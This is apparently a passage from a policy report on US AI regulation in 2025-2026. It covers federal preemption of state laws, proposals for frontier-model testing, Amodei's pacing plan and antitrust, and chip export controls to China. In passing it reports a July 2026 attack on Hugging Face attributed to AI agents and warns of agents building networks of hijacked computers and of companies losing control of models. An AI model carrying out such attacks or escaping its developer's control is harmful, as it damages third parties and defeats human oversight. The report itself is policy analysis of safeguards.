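Catastrophic risk played a small part in the fight. Greene came closest to raising it in a post quoted by the Associated Press, where she wrote that nobody could tell what AI would be able to do in ten years and that preventing states from acting was potentially dangerous. That worry could include loss of control, though she didn't mention it. According to The Markup (2025), the dissenting Republicans talked about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. Davis accused the companies of stealing copyrighted work, harming children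 and canceling conservatives.

These motives would lead people to accept different compromises. A firm exemption for child-safety laws might have satisfied Paxton but not the governors. Someone who mainly feared a catastrophe should prefer a strong federal law to a state one, because a dangerous model can do damage far from its developer's home state. A strong federal law might offend a defender of states' rights, though. In 2025 nobody had to choose between a federal law and state laws, because the moratorium would have taken power from the states without setting federal rules. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* called preemption without a replacement unprecedented.

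### The defense bill and the executive order

In September 2025, Cruz said the moratorium was "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). That autumn, supporters tried to add it to the annual defense bill. The opponents were much the same as before and included Bannon, Hawley, Paul, Sanders, Ron DeSantis and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California (UnHerd, 2025). By December, this attempt had also failed.

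On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't cancel a state's law by executive order, so the order relied on indirect pressure. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money that doesn't go into building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Five months earlier, the Senate had voted to remove a similar link between federal money and state AI laws.

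The administration was slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found in May that other steps had stalled, including the Commerce Department's review of which state laws were onerous. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that Butler runs, answered that the commission has no power to override state law.

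Lawsuits may still have had an effect in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may not have been the only reason for the change, but a state that expects years of litigation can decide to weaken a law it might have defended successfully.

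### The March 2026 framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page framework for a federal AI law that would override state laws the administration considered too burdensome. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, and local authorities could still decide where data centers go. But states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). They also could not penalize a developer when someone else used its product to break the law.

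The exceptions cover two of the complaints conservatives care about most, on children and data centers, but the powers states would lose matter more for severe harm. A state could no longer require a company to test a frontier model or publish a safety plan. If a criminal carried out an attack with a biological weapon made using a company's model, the state could prosecute the criminal but could not penalize the developer for the attack. The framework also proposed no new federal safety duties to replace the state ones.

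Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which favors fewer rules, saw the framework as an attempt to build "a larger tent", according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). House Republican leaders endorsed it at once. Blackburn, who by then had her own plan for a single federal rulebook, called it a roadmap and welcomed the discussion. Republican leaders then planned to attach preemption to a package of child online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. This was a clever way to divide the opposition, because a Republican who had fought the moratorium for the sake of children would now have to vote against a children's bill to protect his state's other AI laws.

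### What Republican-led states did with the freedom they kept

Utah came closest to passing a law on severe risks. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work in sales at Google, wrote HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. It would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue of at least $500 million a year. These large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Employees who reported dangers could have sued if a company retaliated. The bill didn't require a license or government tests, so it was much milder than what Bannon and others asked Trump for that May.

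A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill then died in the state senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI didn't end his career, though his win doesn't prove that Utah's Republicans wanted the bill, since he had other issues to run on. He plans to introduce it again in 2027.

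Texas has a broader AI law, which passed with votes from both parties and took effect in 2026. State agencies and health care providers must tell people when they are dealing with AI. The law also forbids developing AI that encourages people to kill themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The ban on encouraging crime addresses severe harm only slightly. A model that answers an amateur's questions about pathogens may not be encouraging him to do anything, especially if he has already decided to attack. The Associated Press' summary of the law mentions no duty to test a model for dangerous abilities.

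The Florida House blocked DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, so the state's most direct action on frontier models is the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI, which didn't need the legislature's approval.

Republican-led states have thus done little about catastrophic risk with the power they kept, and Democratic states also use the power that Republican leaders defended. California's legislature passed more than a dozen technology laws in 2025, according to Butler. Cruz had complained about Democratic states regulating in this way. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* quotes him as blaming groups that wanted to use "blue state regulations to mandate woke AI". His argument may appeal to more Republicans now that Democrats have won a majority of the governorships. From 2027, Republicans who defend states' rights on AI will more often be siding with Democrats, rather than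 with Sanders and DeSantis as they were in 2025.

### Blocking a law and enacting one

After the Senate vote, Amba Kak, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that "it's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want" and that agreeing on what they did want would be harder. The coalition that defeated the moratorium needed only a shared objection. Hawley wants the federal government to inspect frontier models, while Paul usually opposes new federal regulation, but both could vote to delete the moratorium section. A coalition trying to pass a law has to agree on its text, including which models it covers, what companies must do, who enforces it and what happens to state laws.

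Proposals for a federal law since 2025 have differed most on this last point, and the more recent ones offer some safety rules in exchange for limits on the states:

| Proposal | What states would lose | New safety duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Many AI rules for five years, as a condition of federal money | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development | None |
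| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on how AI systems are built, for three years | Safety plans, independent audits, disclosure of risks |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Audits, safety assessments, incident reports |
| Lori Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Similar, with more incident reporting |

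Jay Obernolte and Trahan released the June draft before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the 269-page draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The largest developers would have had to hire independent auditors every six months and could have owed up to $1 million a day for each violation.

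In several ways these duties were stricter than those in Fiefia's Utah bill, yet he joined 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states in opposing the draft's freeze on state laws. They warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The same objection that stopped the moratorium can therefore stop a federal safety law. This makes it hard to turn the 2025 coalition into one that passes laws, because the industry and many Republicans are unlikely to accept federal rules without some preemption in return.

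The FRONTIER Act was meant to make the exchange more acceptable. States could still protect minors and apply their general laws, but they could not impose new duties on developers in the three areas the federal rules would cover. Those areas are also the core of Fiefia's bill. Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin of Florida emphasized that the act focuses on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

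In November, after the Democrats' election victories, Trahan published an outline of a different rule, floor preemption, under which federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. This should satisfy people who want to keep strong state laws, but it would give companies much less of what they want. A developer might still have to follow several sets of rules, and courts would have to decide which state laws were "more protective" than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, according to Lau and colleagues, so the bill may lose its main Republican author even if it gains support from defenders of state power.

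The populists will matter less for blocking a moratorium in the next Congress, because Democrats will control both chambers and can stop a bare moratorium by themselves. Passing a safety law, however, will require at least four Republican votes in the Senate. Defeating the earlier moratorium also required four Republicans, but those senators did not have to agree on a replacement.

A federal bill could build on a division of responsibilities that some state Republicans already accept. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Paxton told the Associated Press in 2025 that she wanted limited federal "guardrails" on national security and interstate commerce, with states free to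 handle the rest. The White House framework divides responsibilities in a similar way, but it would stop states from regulating AI development without proposing federal rules in their place, while Fiefia wants Congress to write rules for the risks it takes over.

At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect one. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive a law would be. Until Congress acts, state AI laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or, as in Colorado, the state changes them.

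## Where distrust of the companies works against safety proposals

Some measures against severe harm from AI work only if AI companies cooperate with one another or give outsiders access. Conservative populists tend to reject these measures because they distrust the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such measures and asked for limited relief from antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. Josh Hawley rejected the relief outright. Steve Bannon suspected that the companies wanted rules to protect them from rivals.

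### What the executives proposed

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He argued that companies were increasingly using AI to build more capable AI, and that the July attack on Hugging Face showed what could go wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted the companies to slow down without stopping, and he thought that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

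1. **Outside evaluators inside the companies.** Each frontier company would give independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and roughly the access that its own risk staff have. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, and they would report incidents.
2. **Coordination among companies in democratic countries.** The companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. In an example from Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to meet agreed safety standards before its developer went further.
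3. **International cooperation.** Governments, including authoritarian ones, would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this endorsed no specific policy. The first step requires no agreement between competitors, but it depends on each company's goodwill. After Amodei published a second essay on November 30, thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in without giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

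### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a standard problem in game theory. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but whatever the others do, each does better by racing, so they all race. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause received tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused.

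A binding agreement could solve this problem, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. If two carmakers agreed to build fewer cars, a court would not let them argue that this would reduce accidents. A judge could see a joint pause in AI development in much the same way. The Supreme Court has rejected a similar defense from an engineering association, which claimed that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

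The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself to pause under public pressure. The risk is greater if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses, and greatest if the companies sign a formal agreement with one another. The features that would make a pause dependable, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damage it caused.

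Some people doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for one. Antitrust experts pointed to an earlier official statement that lets companies share cybersecurity information. Both sides may be right, since warning a competitor about a dangerous flaw is legally much safer than agreeing on when to train the next model. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says those conversations would be about joint limits on the pace of development, which is legally the riskiest subject the companies could discuss.

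### Hawley's refusal

Congress had considered an antitrust exemption for AI companies before Amodei's essay made it controversial. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defense bill earlier in the year.

Hawley rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies on September 15. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, reposts a Politico report of his answer, "Absolutely not." He said he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". At his subcommittee's hearing on September 30, he again rejected the exemption, as well as any rules written by the companies and any further collusion between them. MeriTalk reports that he declined to judge whether AI threatens humanity and complained about "all of this talk about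 the end of the world, but don't blame us". He preferred to make the companies liable, and the day before the hearing he had announced plans for a bill that would do so.

By declining to judge the danger, Hawley can hold the companies responsible without accepting their forecasts. But he also cannot tell how much harm his refusal of a joint slowdown could do. If a catastrophe is very unlikely, a slowdown would sacrifice competition for almost no benefit. If it is fairly likely, some loss of competition could be worth accepting, and liability is a poor substitute for a slowdown when the damage could exceed everything a company owns.

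Republicans could oppose the exemption at little political risk. Ted Cruz, a free-market conservative, called the executives' request "just lunacy". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulations and an antitrust exemption. By October 7, the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) attributed much the same view to the administration.

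David Sacks, from the tech right, thought the companies could slow down without anyone's permission. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". Taken literally, his proposal is the kind of agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act may forbid. If he meant that each company should decide alone, he did not address the prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to keep building whatever the other does.

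### The moat argument in three cases

Bannon's complaint goes beyond the exemption. As NPR reported, he thinks new rules could give the largest AI companies a "moat", a barrier that keeps rivals out. As an argument against regulation, this needs four premises:

1. Obeying the rules is expensive, and the cost is not much lower for a small company.
2. The largest companies can afford it, but some present or future rivals can't.
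3. The public would be worse off without those rivals.
4. That loss is greater than the harm the rules would prevent.

Economists have made similar arguments for decades. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as "raising rivals' costs", because a constraint that Anthropic accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage if the government imposes it on competitors that have not accepted it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* compares the plan to a 1930s proposal by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for trade associations that would have kept prices high. Swope's plan would have covered only companies with at least 50 employees, a cutoff the article calls "the 'frontier' threshold of its time".

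Suppose a license costs every company $10 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the license, while a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend half. Waiting for approval would also hurt the startup more, because the large company could sell older products in the meantime. The first two premises hold for the startup. They are weaker for a rival that spends $500 million on training its own frontier model, since the license would add only 2% to that cost. The companies most at risk are small ones that adapt models others have published.

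The July attack gives some support to the third premise. According to The American Conservative, guardrails kept Hugging Face, the victim, from using Anthropic's models to analyze the attack, so the company used GLM, a cheaper, freely available model. A licensing requirement that drove such models off the market could have left Hugging Face without a useful tool.

This case is awkward for Bannon because he signed a letter in May asking for government approval of dangerous models before release. His two positions could fit together better if the government paid for small companies' tests.

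Under a system of liability without licensing, a startup can begin work without paying the government, and it owes damages only if it causes harm. The objection that regulation favors large companies therefore mostly fails. Small companies even have a perverse advantage, because they have less to lose in court. Liability can still create a barrier if customers insist on insurance that a startup can't afford, but the barrier is usually lower than under licensing. Liability also answers Bannon's other complaint, that new rules could let the companies shift financial risk onto the public.

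If only the largest companies must pay for audits, the rule slightly helps their smaller rivals, and the second premise fails. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this because it would base its audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN. But the effect depends heavily on where Congress sets the threshold. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, includes the claim that Anthropic circulated sample legislation in Congress with a threshold of 10^25 training operations. The state laws in California and New York use 10^26, and today's frontier models take about 10^27. If the claim is accurate, a company using 1% as much computing power as the leaders would count as a frontier developer. Congress could use the states' higher threshold and leave the rest of the proposal unchanged.

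Auditors could also favor one company over another. The American Conservative objects that METR, the evaluation group Amodei named, gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. According to the article, Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be another evaluator. Payment alone doesn't prove bias, since companies commonly pay their own financial auditors. But an evaluator with close ties to one developer should not decide whether that developer's competitors may release their models.

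Exempting small companies would remove the moat, but it would also exempt the small, Trump-friendly company with the dangerous biology model. People who use the moat argument seldom defend its fourth premise. It looks weakest in this case, because the loss of a few startups, though a good reason to reject a trivial rule, is a poor reason to leave such a model untested.

### A warning can be both self-interested and true

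Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his first essay. The American Conservative argues that a coordinated slowdown would let unprofitable companies cut their spending without fear of being overtaken. Even if this is right, it only gives people a reason to check Amodei's claims, because his company's financial interest doesn't determine whether they are true.

Much of the evidence about the July attack doesn't depend on Amodei. Il Foglio lists three accounts of it, from METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR's ties to Anthropic are a fair reason for caution, but OpenAI had little to gain by inventing an attack by its own agents, and Hugging Face was the victim. Amodei's prediction of a far more destructive attack within a year has much weaker support, and Il Foglio complains that the essay doesn't explain how he arrived at it. A skeptical senator could accept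 that the July attack happened, treat the prediction as one executive's opinion, and still conclude that companies should have to test their models.

Sacks instead argued that the companies' self-interest made a new law unnecessary. He said they already faced huge liability for a damaging cyberattack, so slowing down was good business. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic voluntarily postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. But Anthropic describes its voluntary measures as experiments, so it can end them whenever it likes, and its competitors don't have to follow.

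### Designs that need no exemption

Congress could achieve much of what Amodei wants without letting the companies make agreements with each other. Felstead writes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop when a model reached a defined level of danger, because obeying a law doesn't count as conspiracy.

Amodei moved in this direction in his second essay, proposing mandatory tests by government agencies or organizations they license, and a power to block a model's training or release. He also wanted the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. According to thezvi, Amodei wrote that obeying these rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, which should please Hawley.

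| Design | Antitrust relief | Who sets the limits | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies agree to slow down | Probably needed | The companies | Collusion |
| Private evaluators in each company | Not needed | Each company | Evaluators' ties and limited access |
| Government-run testing | Not needed | Congress or an agency | Delay and lack of expertise |
| Waiting period set by law | Not needed | Congress | Checking that companies comply |
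| Coordination through an agency | Possibly a narrow waiver | The agency | Large companies' influence over officials |

Government-run testing is the easiest design for populists to accept, since Hawley has already proposed it in his bill with Richard Blumenthal. It is also closer to bank supervision, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, because bank inspectors work for the government. Amodei's second essay allows for evaluators who are public employees. But many people with the right skills have worked for the AI companies, so the government would need strict conflict-of-interest rules like those in Hawley's 2023 framework.

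A waiting period would also require inspectors inside the companies. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

A government agency could supervise coordination by collecting incident reports from each company and passing warnings to the others, so that competitors never discuss their plans directly. If the companies needed a common limit on how fast they develop AI, the agency could set it after a public hearing. This would partly meet the objection of Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who said that a few "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules.

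Amodei wanted voluntary coordination alongside legislation because, as he wrote, "passing laws can take time". Until Congress passes a safety law, refusing all coordination leaves each company to decide alone how fast to develop AI. A waiver that expired after a year and required a government official at every meeting could allow coordination in the meantime, but it would still be an antitrust exemption, which Hawley has ruled out.

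## Rivalry with China

Opponents of AI safety legislation often argue that it would slow American companies down and let China overtake them. Conservative populists such as Steve Bannon also want the United States to stay ahead, but they would cut China off from American chips and researchers, then use the time gained to regulate AI at home. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing stricter limits on chip exports but had not agreed on rules for American developers.

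### The race argument

The argument against safety rules has three premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain power that others can't easily take back.
2. Safety rules slow down the leading country's companies.
3. China will not slow down, whatever the United States does.

If all three are true, an American safety law could give China a permanent advantage. President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown in September 2026 by warning that one could help China, according to NPR's September article on Bannon. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret* reports that he dismisses regulation in general for the same reason. Ted Cruz titled the May 2025 hearing at which Sam Altman spoke against prior approval "Winning the AI Race." That summer, Cruz fought for the moratorium on state AI laws. David Sacks and others on the tech right make the same argument.

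The military importance of AI is hard to dispute. Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Defense Department, said in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that the American and Chinese governments both consider the technology "foundational to the future of military superiority". Whether a lead would last is less certain. If a country a few months behind can catch up, losing a month to testing does the United States little harm, because it could catch up too.

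The length of the delay also depends on the rule. A licensing office could hold a model back for months, whereas a company that must report accidents only has some paperwork to do. Trump accepted a short delay in June 2026, when he signed an order for a voluntary framework under which companies share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release. The limit in an earlier draft was 90 days. If a voluntary delay of 30 days would not make the United States lose the race, a compulsory delay of the same length probably would not either.

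The race argument also leaves out the danger from the leader's own models. If an American company lost control of an AI system, its lead over Chinese competitors would do little to limit the harm.

In June the administration also slowed down an American company. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to require a license before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it shut the models off worldwide until the department lifted the controls on June 30 (Khawam and Schnabel, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, 2026).

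*Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reports that the restrictions met swift opposition. Some senators objected in a letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), warning that without a consistent policy, customers would "migrate to models from foreign vendors", including Chinese ones. Their version of the argument about racing China supports a clear statute. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the senators had missed much of what attracts customers to Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington's China Hawks* reports that many companies, including Airbnb and Coinbase, use them because they are often cheaper and easier to customize. Clearer American rules would probably win back only some of those customers.

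### The populist answer

Bannon says the United States can stop China's AI development. "I want to shut it down," he told NPR in September 2026, adding that this was possible "because we give them everything". Americans could "then take our time and set up a regulatory apparatus", he said. He would also expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies.

Bannon's plan gives Republicans who support mandatory testing a better answer to colleagues who ask about China than saying that the race doesn't matter. It takes a tougher position than Trump's on both China and the AI companies. As policy, it works only if a cutoff delays China by more than regulation delays American companies, the expulsions don't hurt American laboratories more than Chinese ones, and Washington uses the time to regulate.

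Senator Josh Hawley proposed cutting AI ties with China before he proposed AI testing. He introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek unveiled a low-cost model that sent American technology stocks down. The bill would ban imports and exports of AI technology between the two countries, starting 180 days after enactment. It would also forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese companies, universities and government bodies. A company that broke the research ban could pay up to $100 million and lose its federal contracts. Hawley's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, also lists a ban on investing in Chinese AI.

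The research ban covers Chinese nationals only if they work for a Chinese institution. A Chinese citizen employed by OpenAI could keep the job, so the bill stops well short of the expulsions Bannon proposed. In other ways the bill is extremely broad, defining AI to include any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", such as a spreadsheet. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill risked hurting American technical dominance.

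The import ban in Hawley's bill could have hurt Hugging Face, which used the Chinese model GLM to analyze the July 2026 attack on its systems. If downloading a model counts as importing it, the bill would have made downloading GLM illegal.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists Hawley as the bill's only sponsor and shows no action after it went to the Judiciary Committee. The bill deals with China and would not require an American company to test anything. Hawley proposed testing in a separate bill eight months later.

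Humans First, which organized the May 2026 letter asking for government approval of dangerous models, has now asked for both parts of Bannon's program. Gold reports that the group's October platform, "America First AI Policy", proposes export controls and visa restrictions. Visa restrictions can be much milder than expulsion if they only keep out new arrivals.

### How far a cutoff would delay China

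Bannon exaggerates when he says that the United States gives China everything. China has capable engineers and plenty of electricity, but it struggles to make advanced chips, partly because American restrictions limit its access to the necessary equipment. A stricter embargo would therefore exploit a weakness.

An embargo still wouldn't shut down Chinese AI. Allen told NPR that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China despite the controls, including some at military research organizations, and those chips will keep working. Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries. To close this loophole, the Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16, 2026, requiring overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American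 AI* (2026). The rule also adds license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

Controls can be useful without stopping China completely. If, for illustration, they slowed Chinese progress by a fifth, China would fall another 2.4 months behind every year. A testing law that delayed every American model by two months would set the United States back two months only once, because developers could work on the next model during the tests. The controls would offset that delay in ten months. At the same rate, they would take five years to offset an extra year of safety research, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei would like to have.

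The delay might also shrink as Chinese chipmakers improve. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against an embargo. Without competition from Nvidia, China's Huawei gets a protected home market in which to grow and refine its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes this argument and would profit from the sales, but it is plausible. It is also a reason to restrict chipmaking equipment along with the chips.

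Chinese companies can also catch up through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told a House committee in April 2026 that they create near-frontier models this way. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation in a February memo. OpenAI competes with them, but if the accusation is true, a chip embargo would leave much of the problem unsolved.

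"Near-frontier" could mean three months behind or twelve. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. An American license could not keep such a model from an amateur who wants to make a biological weapon. Testing American models would give the government about a year's warning of each new danger if Chinese open-weight models were a year behind, but little time to prepare if they were three months behind.

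Distillation also weakens the race argument. A Chinese company that learns mainly from American models can't get far ahead of them, so a slowdown in the United States would slow that company too. This would be less true of a long slowdown, because Chinese companies would have more time and reason to develop their own methods.

### What expelling Chinese researchers would cost

NPR's article on Bannon cites a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American companies or universities in 2019. Years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions, which suggests that expelling Chinese researchers, as Bannon proposes, would remove people who would otherwise have stayed. Many would presumably go to work for Chinese companies, so the policy would slow the United States and speed up China, the reverse of what his plan requires. The study doesn't give the share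 of American laboratories' staff who are Chinese, so it can't show how much an expulsion would harm them.

The proposal responds to a real security problem. An employee with access to a model's weights could steal them, and a foreign government may be able to pressure an employee whose family it controls. According to Khawam and Schnabel, officials had considered barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models but left the idea out of the June executive order after the industry objected. The Anthropic directive then had the same effect at one company for more than two weeks, because the company's foreign employees lost access along with everyone else.

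Khawam and Schnabel propose vetting foreign employees according to how risky their access is, with the most attention to people who work with weights, source code and unreleased models. A presidential memorandum in June had already listed help with vetting among the services that security agencies could offer AI companies. Expelling Chinese nationals wouldn't stop American employees from stealing weights, so companies could extend the same checks to them.

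### The fight over chip exports

The main opponents of chip sales in Congress are China hawks, politicians of both parties who want a hard line toward Beijing. In 2025 they failed to enact the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them abroad. Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana tried to add it to the annual defense bill. Sacks urged senators to remove it, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). Nvidia also lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill.

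In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China still couldn't buy. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department began to review H200 license applications case by case instead of presuming it would deny them, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

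Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the licensing records public on November 19, 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the US government had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists the largest named buyers as Tencent with 150,000, Alibaba with 75,000 and Baidu with 43,000. The carmaker BYD had approval for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing, and together they account for about 31% of the approved chips.

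The licensing records are better evidence of what the administration was willing to let Nvidia sell than of what China received. Outlook India reports that none of the H200s had arrived by May, and a Commerce official said in July that very few had shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them to China. But The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with deep military ties bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist.

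The chip sales are still hard to reconcile with the race argument. The administration rejected safety rules because China might catch up, yet it was approving the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese companies. The two policies are consistent only if the sales help the United States keep its lead, for example by holding Huawei back. If they don't, delivering all the approved chips would probably have helped China more than a month of testing in the United States would.

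Most Republicans had said little about the H200 decision when Trump made it. In November 2026, after a personal scandal involving Huang, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate leader John Thune both said that new limits had growing support or were likely to pass. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes the three bills that congressional leaders chose for the defense bill:

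| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restricts remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Further restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China and requires US permission to service restricted machines |

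On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the bills in the defense bill. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it does every year, and Trump had to sign it.

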